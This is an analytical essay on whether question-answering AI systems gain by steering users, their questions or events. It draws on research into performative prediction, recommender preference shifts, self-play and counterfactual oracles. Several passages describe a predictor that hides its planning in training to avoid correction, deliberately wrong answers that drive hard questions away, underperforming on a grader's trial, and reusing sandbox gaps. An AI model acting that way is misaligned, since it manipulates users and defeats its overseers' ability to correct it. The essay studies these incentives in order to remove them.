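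A system that can only return answers can't build users. But its answers can affect which questions people ask later, and there are several ordinary ways this could happen:

- **Discouraging hard questions:** if a system answers questions about tax law slowly, vaguely or wrongly, people will probably stop asking them.
- **Steering users to familiar topics:** a system could end each answer by suggesting a follow-up question that it can answer well.
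- **Making the world simpler to describe:** if the river forecaster's reports persuaded the town to build a dam that keeps the water level constant, the forecasts would become trivial.

None of these requires a system that seeks easy questions. People who notice that a system is bad at tax law have good reason to take their tax questions elsewhere, so an easier mix of questions is weak evidence of steering.

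A narrow range of questions can raise a system's score even if the questions are no easier at first, because a system that keeps learning can master a few kinds of question faster than many. But a narrow range would lower its score if it couldn't learn to answer those questions.

### What an easier mix is worth

Suppose a system is right on 99 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones. If a share h of its questions are hard, its average accuracy is 0.99 − 0.39h. Reducing the share of hard questions from half to a tenth raises the average from 0.795 to 0.951, a gain of 0.156 points per question.

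Suppose someone asks a hard question, and a deliberately wrong answer would lead them to ask mostly easy questions from then on. The wrong answer loses the system an expected 0.6 points, since an honest attempt would have been right 60 percent of the time. The system gains back 0.468 points over the next three questions and 0.624 over the next four, so after the fourth it has gained more than it lost.

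This result is sensitive to how much the wrong answer would really change.

| Effect of the wrong answer | Later questions needed to recover 0.6 points |
|---|---|
| Hard questions certainly fall from 50 to 10 percent | 4 |
| The same fall, but with only a 10 percent chance of happening | 39 |
| Hard questions certainly fall from 50 to 49 percent | 154 |
| Any fall, if only the present question counts | Never |

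The last row is the case of a myopic objective.

The calculation also assumes that easy questions replace the hard ones. Suppose the system would otherwise get 1,000 questions, half of them hard, and score 795 points in total. If it only drives hard questions away until they make up a tenth of the mix, about 556 questions remain. Its average score per question rises to 0.951, but its total falls to about 528. A system that maximizes its average therefore has reason to drive hard questions away, but one that maximizes this total has reason to do so only if it gets easy questions in their place.

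### Systems that changed their own inputs

The most direct experiments on this claim date from 2020 and used systems that were tiny even for that time. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing their own inputs. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behavior causes. Such a shift can be harmless or even desirable. An effective collision alarm causes one, because drivers who hear it crash less often.

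Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. They built two very simple tests to see which learning methods reveal an incentive that the designers intended to keep hidden.

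In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness on the next turn. The learner can accept a larger error now (an extra 0.25 in squared error) to make its next task easier.

In the other test, the learner chooses each turn whether to *cooperate* or *defect*. Cooperating lowers the present reward by half a point but raises the next reward by a full point. Always cooperating gives 0 per turn, and always defecting gives −0.5. The researchers set the learner to count only the present reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up points now for an easier situation later, as in the example of the deliberately wrong answer.

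| Learning method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, which adjusts predictions to reduce the present error | Almost never sacrificed present accuracy |
| REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning, counting only the present reward | Almost never cooperated persistently |
| Either method with population-based training added | Often failed, especially with many learners and frequent selection |
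| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE process tuning it | Failed only when the second process counted more than one turn |
| Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, counting only the present reward | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs |

Population-based training runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent. Even if each learner is trained to maximize only its present reward, the selection step can still favor learners whose earlier choices made their present task easier.

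Q-learning failed for another reason. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly receives 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. Cooperating can then look about as good as defecting, although defecting would always add half a point on the present turn. To get this result, the researchers had to start the learner just after a cooperative turn and give it an invented memory of defecting for a poor reward; otherwise, it always learned to defect.

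I find these failures more informative than their small scale suggests. In most versions of the second test, the learner was a single adjustable number with no access to earlier turns, so it couldn't have worked out that cooperating would help it later. If the training process itself selects for this kind of behavior, the behavior therefore doesn't require premise 3 of the six-step argument, that the system can work out what would raise its score.

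Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click. Showing a user an article in the top position increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users came back more often when the top article interested them more. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

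The researchers had built this feedback into the simulation, so the narrowing itself is little evidence about real audiences. They found that population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. When the two methods were equally accurate, population-based training caused more change only above 60 percent accuracy, and less at low accuracy. It seems that only fairly good predictors could benefit from changing their users.

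They also tried moving the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice would benefit another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests but made no clear difference in the news simulation.

### Recommenders and their users' preferences

The question of what someone will click on is easier to answer if the person's tastes are predictable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that recommendation algorithms which maximize clicks do so by changing users' preferences to make the users more predictable. A blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), calls this a bold and surprising claim and asks for the evidence. Such evidence is hard to find partly because a recommender can make people more predictable just by showing them a channel they will like, without changing what they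 want.

In simulations, an algorithm can learn to do what Russell describes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender on five simulated users, each of whom received 30 political articles. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on articles from their own side to a maximum of 75 percent.

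With the left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the series learning what they liked. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more likely to click on later left-wing articles. Given the strongly left-wing user's starting preferences, each right-wing article lost the recommender about 0.3 expected clicks, but could raise the chance of a click on every later left-wing article. The recommender exploited polarization with every user except the centrist.

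*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a long-term recommender with a myopic one. Simulated users with certain preferences chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. The long-term recommender moved users strongly toward one such set of preferences and scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one. But judged by the users' original preferences, what they consumed scored −0.08 under the long-term recommender and 1.99 under the myopic one. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though much less.

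Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the long-term system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise built polarization into their simulated users. Both simulations are good evidence about what the algorithms do when steering works, but they don't show how well steering works on real people.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, explain why this matters so much. They split a predictor's loss after its release into two parts:

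R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

Here φ is the old predictor, θ is the new one, and R(φ, θ) is the new predictor's loss if people go on behaving as they did under the old one. Reducing the first part is *learning*. The part in brackets is the change in loss caused by people responding to the new predictor, and reducing it is *steering*. In the example of easy and hard questions, learning to answer 70 percent of the hard questions instead of 60 percent would add 0.05 points per question at the original mix. Steering users until only a tenth of their questions were hard would add 0.156 points per question without any learning.

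Hardt and colleagues prove that a company can't gain much from steering people if nothing it does would change them much. In their model, competition reduces each company's ability to change people. Competition may work differently for a question-answering AI, since a user who takes hard questions to a rival leaves the first system with an easier mix of questions.

Steering may also conflict with the first advantage, knowledge. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A system that steered its current users toward easy questions might therefore learn less that applies to other people.

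Evidence from real users is mixed and mostly indirect. Tech Policy Press' *From filter bubbles echo chambers and rabbit holes to feedback loops* describes studies in which automated accounts that watched partisan videos tended to receive more of them. Other experiments found that political advertisements and cable news can cause small changes in opinion. These findings cover separate links in a possible loop between what people see, think and click on. A large randomized experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), found that a temporary campaign on a platform led to lasting changes in engagement. Its evidence suggests that the recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign. This is not evidence that the recommender was making users easier to predict.

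The largest of these studies, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), found that viewing broadened in one respect. In an experiment on about 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025, one group kept an older version of the recommender while the other received every update. The updates increased total viewing and moved it from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles. The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, measured viewing across the whole audience, which can become more varied even while each person watches a narrower range. They didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed.

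### When easier questions gain nothing

A system has no incentive to influence which questions it gets if someone else has fixed the list in advance, as in a written exam. The same is true if its answers can't affect later questions, for example when each question comes from a different person who never sees the earlier answers. Taking away the system's memory is not enough to remove the incentive. The cooperating learners had no record of earlier turns, but their choices still affected what came next. A fixed list still leaves the incentive to influence the events a question is about, as with self-fulfilling predictions.

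Grading relative to difficulty can also remove the advantage. Suppose the grader gives one point for a correct answer and then subtracts the accuracy expected on questions of that kind, 0.99 for easy ones and 0.60 for hard ones. The system's expected score is then zero on both kinds, so an easier mix of questions does not raise it.

But this gives the system an incentive to have its questions rated as hard. If the grader mistakes an easy question for a hard one, the system's expected score on it rises from zero to 0.39. Suppose the grader sets the ratings with a trial of 100 easy questions, worth one point each. If the system deliberately answers only 60 correctly instead of 99, it loses 39 points but gets easy questions rated as hard, and it makes up the loss after 100 more easy questions. If the trial carries no points, the system loses nothing by doing this.

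Graders could base the ratings on how well other systems do. That prevents this trick, but the mix of easy and hard questions may matter again. If other systems get 98 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones right, our system's expected score is 0.01 points on an easy question and 0.10 on a hard one, so it would benefit from harder questions.

*Self-play* training gives some evidence of how grading by difficulty works in practice. One language model writes questions and another, often a copy of it, tries to answer them. If the writer earned points for correct answers, trivial questions would score best. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a common reward for the writer is instead one minus the share of attempts that succeed, as long as some succeed and some fail. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) reports that a writer with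 this type of reward produced steadily harder questions during training. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found the same trend in another self-play system. In both systems the writer chose the questions, and their difficulty moved in the direction the reward favored. In the first system, a network of linked facts limited the writer's choice.

Rewarding difficulty can favor bad questions too. Suppose the solver makes eight independent attempts at each question. Under the common rule, a question it can only guess at, with a one-in-eight chance of being right, would earn the writer about 0.53 points on average. A sound question that it gets right half the time would earn slightly less, about 0.50. When no answer key exists, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) gives the writer one point if some but not all of the attempts agree, and nothing otherwise. This discourages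 both trivial and hopeless questions, although a vague question could still earn the point if its vagueness produced that mix of answers.

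## Does training produce a system that pursues accuracy this way?

An incentive changes what a system does only if training has produced a system that acts on it. Developers train most question-answering systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to lower its loss on examples. A model that predicts well after many such steps might do so by looking for anything that would lower its loss, as premise 5 of the six-step argument assumes, or it might have learned many patterns that happen to work.

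In the 2022 forum discussion that supplied the camera example, the original poster considers *offline* training, which uses a fixed set of records that the predictor can't affect. Nobody acts on its outputs during training, so manipulating people never improves its accuracy. The poster still expects trouble from a sufficiently general predictor, which would know that people will act on its predictions once it is in use. During training, it would also have made thousands of small decisions per second about which inputs to attend to, which calculations to prioritize and when to stop. Training would have tuned all of these decisions to serve accuracy. If the predictor later became able to break into the computer it runs on, the natural way to generalize would be to use that ability for accuracy too. The poster offers this as a default assumption and grants that a general predictor need not be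 a consequentialist.

A critic replied that this story comes from imagining a consequentialist in a box and asking what it would do. People make real predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating. The critic tried to show with formulas why that difference matters.

### The loss that training reduces

Let y be what a predictor sees and x what then happens. Let f(y) be the prediction that predictor f makes, and ℓ(f(y), x) the loss on that one prediction. In slightly simplified notation, the critic's basic quantity is

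L(m, f) = E[ℓ(f(y), x)],

where E is the average over the inputs and outcomes that occur while people use predictor m. So L(m, f) is the loss of f on data that m has shaped.

A consequentialist model f would minimize L(f, f), its loss on data that its own predictions have shaped. It could lower this loss by fitting the world better or by changing the world. Training instead lowers L(m, f), the loss of f on data collected while whichever version m was in use. Those data stay the same while f changes. Hardt and colleagues use the same two quantities to separate learning from steering.

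If developers keep retraining on new data, the process comes to rest only when f is already the best predictor for the data it shapes. The critic measures the distance from that point by

L*(f) = L(f, f) − min L(f, g),

where the minimum runs over all the predictors g that training could have produced. L* is the amount by which the best rival would beat f on f's own data.

The earlier event whose chance is 0.1 + 0.6p when the forecaster announces p shows how far apart these measures can be.

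| Forecast | True chance | L(f, f), Brier | Best possible loss on the same data | L*(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1000 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

A consequentialist would announce 0. Retraining that started there would still move toward 0.25, although the loss would rise at every round.

The critic applies the same reasoning to a prediction made worse now so that later ones will be easier. The part of the model that produced it raised the loss on the current data, so gradient descent weakens that part. The later gain could outweigh this correction if training minimized L(f, f), but ordinary training doesn't count that gain. Easier questions don't lower L* either, because they would also be easier for the rival g.

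Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyze predictors of this kind mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it shapes, which is the case where L* is zero. They prove that retraining converges to such a model if the loss curves upward steeply and smoothly enough and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The conditions on the loss fit neural networks poorly, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reworks the framework to make the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can have a much higher loss than the best available model. They treat this as a shortcoming and develop methods for reaching the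 best model. For someone worried about manipulation, this gap is reassuring, because it means training can reach a different model from the one a consequentialist would choose.

### Offline, online and trial-and-error training

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time when nobody makes a forecast, and announcing a probability p of heads changes the chance of heads to 0.45 + 0.3p.

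| Training | Forecast reached | True chance afterwards | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, on records from before anyone made forecasts | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.234 |
| Repeated retraining that takes each new set of records as given | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.230 |
| Trying forecasts and keeping what scores best | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

The last forecast has the lowest loss and is the furthest from the truth.

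Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, sort common training methods this way. Gradient descent on a stream of outcomes belongs in the second row because it treats each outcome as a fixed number. Q-learning belongs in the third, as do policy-gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning that makes an output more likely if a high score followed it. Neither distinguishes a score earned by being right from one earned by changing the outcome. A search over training settings also belongs in the third row if it judges each setting by the total loss over a long run. This is why Krueger and colleagues found that an outer selection process could bring out an incentive that gradient descent had not brought out. They describe offline training as a common but potentially brittle way to keep such incentives hidden, since practitioners may not realize that changing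 the method could reveal them.

Treutlein and Hudson also consider an offline system that has learned an accurate model of the world, including its own influence, and has learned to match its forecasts to its beliefs. It never learned to choose a forecast for its effects, because doing so brought no advantage on old records. They show that such a system could settle only on a forecast that is true once announced, which is 0.643 for the coin. A system can therefore understand its influence without exploiting it. They also caution that a model may pursue some other objective in new situations, even if training rewarded the right behavior on every example. This caution applies to every row of the table.

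### Could a system do this without practice?

The post's author replied that the data in offline training can't respond to the model at all, which makes that setting even tamer than the critic's. The author worried instead that a very capable system could work out how to influence the world on the first try, without having learned to do so by trial and error. Until it tried, it would behave exactly like a harmless predictor. While it was weak, it would predict well because it knew no better way to score well. Once it understood its situation, it would keep predicting well to avoid being changed. There would be no obvious reason for training to favor the harmless model, and by the time the other model acted, it would be too late to correct it.

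One of the critic's two replies was that many models would behave identically in training. For example, a model could predict perfectly until release and then crash with an error message or display a picture of a paperclip. Such models have the same training loss as the secret consequentialist, so the loss gives no reason to expect one over the others.

The other concerned gradual learning. Gradient descent improves models that partly work, so an imperfect consequentialist would have to come before a perfect one. It would sometimes wrongly conclude that training was over and give a prediction meant to change the world. That prediction would be less accurate, so gradient descent would weaken the planning behind it. The critic admitted that this correction could also teach a model to hide its planning, but thought a model could much more easily learn not to plan this way than learn to do it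 undetected.

I think the critic is right about what training of this kind rewards, and the author doesn't really dispute it. But training corrects only behavior that raises the loss on the training data. After offline training ends, no more data come in, so nothing corrects the system's later behavior. Retraining wouldn't correct the bank forecaster from earlier either. Its forecasts of 0.10 and 0.98 are both true once announced, so L* is zero for both, although one of them causes a bank run.

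The comparison with crashing models shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question. Nothing in ordinary training leads toward a crash on release day, whereas a system that already directs its own calculations toward accuracy has part of what a consequentialist needs. Some prediction problems may also require planning. For example, a system may have to work out good chess moves itself to predict a strong player's next move. But working out someone else's plan, or deciding which calculation to run next, does not yet amount to choosing an answer for its effect on the reader. The author gives no mechanism for that last step, and has conceded having no theorem and not knowing which kind of model training would favor.

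The argument from gradual learning is plausible, but it depends on the order in which abilities appear. A model that starts to plan around its influence while it is still bad at recognizing training will make mistakes that reveal this planning and can be corrected. If it learns to recognize training first, it may not make those mistakes.

The author also pointed out two ways to lower L* without predicting well. In one, a system takes over its input channel and fills it with random noise. No rival could then do better than chance, so L* would be close to zero. The critic replied that this equilibrium is unstable. While any pattern remains in the noise, the predictor can either remove it or predict it, and gradient descent favors predicting it because that lowers the loss immediately.

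This reply works when making noise competes with making good predictions, but not when the noise is a side effect of the forecast and involves no such tradeoff. Suppose a forecast of p makes the chance of an event 0.25 + 0.5p. Retraining then leads from any starting point to a forecast of 0.5, where the event is a coin toss. So the author is right that a low L* doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and the critic is right that training wouldn't search for noise. L* describes where retraining stops, and minimizing it isn't the objective of any training step.

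Second, the author suggested that a system could get extra computing power and beat every rival in the comparison, which would push L* below zero. The critic answered that the rivals would have the same computing power, which is true if the comparison is between programs on the same hardware. The suggestion also has a more basic problem, because a model in ordinary offline training has no way to get more compute for an answer, so there are no successful attempts for gradient descent to strengthen.

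### Using resources and acquiring them

A forum discussion of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, made a similar point without the mathematics. One participant argued that an AI that can answer a complicated technical question must be able to use resources to do so, much as Yudkowsky argues that answering takes goals. Another agreed, but said it didn't follow that the AI could get more resources. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, wouldn't take over the world even with infinite computing power, because it considers only chess moves, just as a language model considers only next words. Someone else added that a calculator also uses resources to multiply two 100-digit numbers.

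The first participant replied that a system able to answer any technical question must be able to model the outside world and predict what it would do there. The answer was that this model need not affect the system's choices. The system could represent that certain words would lead people to upgrade its hardware, and still not rate those words any higher. Premise 3 of the six-step argument could then be true of the system even though premise 5 was false.

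This distinction still seems right to me, but the comparison with Deep Blue no longer fits well. GPT-2's words only appeared on a screen. When developers connect a language model to other software, its next words can be a command that a computer carries out, so the fact that every option is a next word no longer limits what the options can do.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) defends a broader version of the same distinction. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a task with a limited scope and a deadline, and argues that instrumental convergence applies only to goals of "indefinite scope and duration". Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and making it more intelligent wouldn't change that. Seeking long-term resources would be wasted effort on such a task, and training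 can suppress wasted effort, including planning unrelated to the task.

Drexler also objects to the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. Reward is a signal that developers use to adjust a model, and it need not be something the model values. When researchers trained one system on several Atari games, they had to keep rescaling the scores to make the training work, because they couldn't add them up as if they measured a single good.

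The argument from bounded tasks is strongest against the claims that a system would seek easier questions or accumulate resources over the long term. It is weaker against the claim that a system would seek resources it can use before the answer is due. As the voting example showed, a single hard question can make more searches or more computing power worth having, and a task is bounded in practice only if the system's score or its surroundings limit the resources it uses. Drexler himself warned against giving a system trained by reinforcement learning read and write access to the internet and the goal of maximizing the money flowing into certain accounts. Such a system might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from falling prices.

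He restated his position in *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026. He accepts that instrumental convergence follows for systems that act on final goals, but denies that training produces such systems by default. Developers select models for performing tasks and don't measure a model's own survival. He lists reinforcement learning in an interactive environment as one of the conditions that could still produce self-preserving behavior, but notes that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often or at all.

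### Reinforcement learning with search and code

Developers now commonly train language models in two stages. The model first learns to predict text. It then attempts tasks with tools, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to good results. Each attempt is called an *episode* and may include many searches and calculations. According to *Traverse* (2026), several groups in 2025 taught models when and how to search by rewarding only the outcome, without showing them examples of the reasoning in between.

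*ABSeeker* (2026) gives the usual reward. If τ is the full record of an episode, a the model's final answer and a* the verified answer, then

r(τ) = 1 if a = a*, and 0 otherwise.

Under this rule, a search receives no reward of its own, but training reinforces the searches that came before correct answers. That signal is crude in a long episode, where many searches find nothing useful, so researchers have begun to reward the steps as well. *ABSeeker* scores each step against clues recovered from the verified answer. *OASES* (2026) rewards a search according to how much the new information improves the model's ability to answer. If the model would have been right 30 percent of the time before a search and 50 percent after it, the search is rewarded for the improvement. This is close to the measure of the value of information that Bostrom cites, except that developers now use it as a reward.

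Not every design pushes in this direction. *Traverse* applies the final reward only to the last segment of an episode, so training doesn't directly strengthen or weaken the uncertain exploration before it. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a model trained on about 2,000 questions with web search, page reading and a sandbox for running Python code. Its reward combined correctness and answer format with penalties for some search behavior. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that both the choice of intermediate reward and the steps that receive it affect training. These are research models, some fairly small, and the largest developers may set their rewards differently.

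Such training bears on the four advantages very unevenly:

| Advantage | What training with tools reinforces |
|---|---|
| Firsthand experience | Gathering information, strongly and sometimes directly, though most of it is reading; running code is closer to an experiment |
| More computing power | Using more steps and calculations when they lead to correct answers, within the limits that developers set |
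| Control over inputs | Choosing what to read; tampering with the grade only if the model can reach the grader and the attempt succeeds |
| Narrow, easy range of questions | Usually nothing |

Using a computing allowance is different from enlarging it. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compares its search model with others under the same budget of interactions. If every training episode enforces such a limit, the model never practices exceeding it. But if a gap in the sandbox lets a program run longer, and the extra time produces a correct answer, training will reinforce using the gap.

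A fixed answer key also prevents the model from raising its score by influencing the world. Treutlein and Hudson's classification implies that a policy-gradient method would reinforce such influence if it did raise the score. If a developer used the same method to train a forecaster on live events, while people read and acted on its forecasts, the developer would train it to cause bank runs whenever doing so raised its score.

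A model's answers usually don't affect which questions it gets in later episodes, because developers draw the questions from a list. Even if an answer did change later questions, training wouldn't credit that answer with the benefit. If a deliberately wrong answer led to fewer hard questions, the lost points would count against that answer, while the gains would count in favor of whatever the model did in the later episodes. The exceptions are self-play, where a model writes its own questions, and training on long conversations, where an early reply can affect what the user asks next and the reward covers the whole conversation.

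This training also changes the debate about premise 5. One forum writer rejects the idea that large predictive models would become schemers, but thinks that training hard on outcomes may well produce some kind of persistent consequentialist reasoning. I find that reasonable. A model that has earned reward thousands of times by noticing what it lacks, finding a way to get it and trying again after a failure has practiced the pattern that the critic of the 2022 post said nobody trains for. But it has practiced this within single episodes, with the tools provided, so the evidence is much better for a disposition to seek information about the present question than for plans that reach beyond it.

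### What to find out about a system's training

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests predicting what training will produce by drawing a causal graph of how a pattern of reasoning comes to gain influence. Its example is a coding agent whose reward adds the number of tests passed to a score from another model. For a question-answering AI, someone drawing such a graph would need to establish these facts:

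1. Did the training data come from before the system's answers were in use, or did those answers help to shape them? In the second case, how often do developers retrain?
2. Does the method treat outcomes as given, or does it strengthen any output that a good score followed?
3. When does an episode begin and end, and can a reward depend on anything that happens after the answer?
4. Which steps earn a reward apart from the final answer, and which cost points? Does the charge for computing cover every computer the system can reach?
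5. What grades the answers: a fixed key, a program, another model or a person? Could the system alter the grade or persuade the grader during training?
6. Who chooses the questions, and could one answer affect the next question within the same episode?
7. Does anything select among whole versions of the system, such as a search over training settings or a decision to keep the version that users return to most?
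8. Which tools did the system have in training, and which has it gained since? A limit that held in every training episode may be missing after release.
9. Does training continue on records of real use? If so, the answers to the other questions can change without anyone deciding to change them.

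## Objectives and training methods meant to remove the incentives

Several researchers have proposed ways to score or train a question-answering system so that it gains nothing by seeking the four advantages. Most of these methods deal with what happens after people read an answer and act on it, so they work best against the incentives to control events and to get easier questions. The incentives to get better data and more computing power are harder to remove, because both can also help before the system answers, and a system that can search the web or run programs may get them without influencing anyone.

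### Grading only the answers nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle earns points only for answers that nobody read before the outcome was known. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe how it would work:

1. Someone asks a question whose outcome a computer can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The system answers, and a random draw decides what happens to the answer.
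3. Usually, the operators switch the system off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally, say 1 percent of the time, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated grader waits for the outcome and rewards the system by a proper scoring rule.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the last case an *erasure*. If o is the answer and F the outcome, the reward is

R = I · S(F, o),

where S is the scoring rule and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. People can't react to an answer they never see, so o can't influence F in the cases that count. The system does best by stating the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer.

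In the bank example, customers see no forecast in an erasure and presumably stay calm, so the bank fails with probability 0.10. A forecast of 0.10 then has an expected Brier loss of 0.09, compared with about 0.86 for a forecast of 0.98, because no panic follows to make the higher forecast true. The best forecast is therefore 0.10, and it remains accurate when people read it.

Other forecasts become false once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, when nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When people saw the prediction, a company made 70 percent of its erasure profit plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erasures, and its error in them fell to zero. It correctly predicted that one company would make 6 in an erasure,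 but showing people that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been true once announced, but the training did not reward the network for giving it.

This gap can be large when people use a forecast to prevent what it predicts. If a town closes its floodgates whenever it hears a flood warning, a counterfactual oracle will predict the damage that would occur with the gates open. That forecast is useful as long as the town understands that it assumes the gates are open.

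The design has other drawbacks. With a 1 percent erasure rate, 1,000 graded answers require about 100,000 questions, and the operators lose those 1,000 answers. The grader also needs an outcome to measure, so the AI can usefully answer "Will this treatment work?" only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure, without a forecast to encourage them.

Randomly hiding answers removes the system's gain from influencing events through the answer. The system might still gain from interfering with the automated grader, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume nobody can manipulate. More data and computing power would also still improve the graded answers. The system can't use an answer to get these resources in time, but it might get them by other means before it answers.

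The incentive to get easier questions disappears only if each answer is a separate episode. If the system instead maximizes its total reward, it still gains from the deliberately wrong answer that drives hard questions away. Because only 1 percent of answers receive any reward, the expected loss from the wrong answer falls from 0.6 points to 0.006. But the gain on each later question shrinks by almost the same factor, so the gains still make up for the loss after four questions. Rubi and Johannes make the same point without the numbers in a forum post, *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023). A counterfactual oracle that cares about later questions can distort the answers people do read in order to influence what they ask next.

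### Repeated questions and several oracles

Operators who wanted an answer are likely to ask again after an erasure, so hiding the first answer no longer rules out the bank run. Suppose the bank's forecasters know this will happen. The first forecast then counts only when the customers probably read the second. If the second forecast is 0.98, the customers panic, and the best first forecast is about 0.97. If the second is 0.10, the best first forecast is also 0.10.

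For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking another oracle the same question after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably do so anyway, perhaps in different words, because they would want an answer to every question. An answer to a related question can also reveal the hidden answer. If customers read that the bank will probably miss its next interest payment, they can infer that it is likely to fail without seeing that forecast.

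The same problem arises if two companies each have a counterfactual oracle and publish the answers. Each oracle predicts what would happen if people saw the other's forecast but not its own. In the coin example, announcing a forecast of p makes the chance of heads 0.45 + 0.3p. If one oracle announces 0.60, the other should announce 0.63. The first should then announce 0.639, and the forecasts continue toward 0.643, which is accurate once announced. This is harmless with the coin, but in the bank example the two oracles could settle on either 0.10 or 0.98.

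Designers could try to have the system predict a world in which no oracles exist. Rubi and Johannes point out that nobody knows how to train for this, because no random draw can produce such a world to observe. The system's predictions would also be less useful the more that world differed from ours.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the system to a short list of answers that the designers consider safe. For example, it might choose which company on a list will have the best-performing stock next week and receive a larger reward the higher that company ranks. The reward can also depend on human judgment. A funder could support both the project that the system recommends and a randomly chosen one, then reward the system according to how much better its choice turned out. The design limits what the system can do with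 an answer, but it doesn't remove any of the system's incentives on the current question. Even an answer as short as "The bank will fail" could start a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They also require each answer to be a separate episode, because several safe messages can add up to a dangerous one. For example, two oracles that each supply five binary digits can together specify any of 1,024 messages.

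### Myopia and consequence-blindness

Both designs need a myopic system, one whose goal concerns only the present question, but scoring each question separately doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Rubi and Johannes distinguish myopia from the stricter property of being *consequence-blind*, which means that the oracle ignores any connection between its choice of prediction and the world it is predicting.

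A consequence-blind oracle is always myopic, but a myopic one may still cause a bank run to make its present forecast more accurate. The consequence-blind forecaster would treat the customers' behavior as fixed, so it must assume something about the forecast they will see. Rubi and Johannes suggest having it predict as if a simpler forecaster were in its place, one that always gives the same probabilities. If this stand-in always announces 0.20, the customers would stay calm, so the system announces 0.10. If the stand-in always announces 0.60, the customers would panic, so the system announces 0.98. The designers' choice of stand-in therefore determines which outcome the system predicts and helps bring about, even though the system isn't steering toward either.

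Rubi and Johannes consider myopia "quite likely necessary" for a safe oracle because every method they examine for counting later answers, including totals and weighted averages, gives the system an incentive to influence what people ask next.

They think myopia may even be close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous self-fulfilling predictions are. Such a prediction usually comes true because people go along with it, and they tend not to if they can see it will end badly for them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it fails when an action is sensible for each person and harmful for everyone together. For example, a customer who expects a bank run has good reason to withdraw money before others do.

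Records of past events can't show designers which kind of system they have trained, since no prediction made in training affected its own outcome. Several pairs of policies would therefore earn exactly the same score:

- One system reports its honest probabilities, and another reports whatever has the best expected score. Suppose a forecast of 80 percent would be true once announced, and so would a forecast of 30 percent. The second system would choose 80 percent, because its expected Brier loss is 0.16 instead of 0.21. The first has no reason to prefer either.
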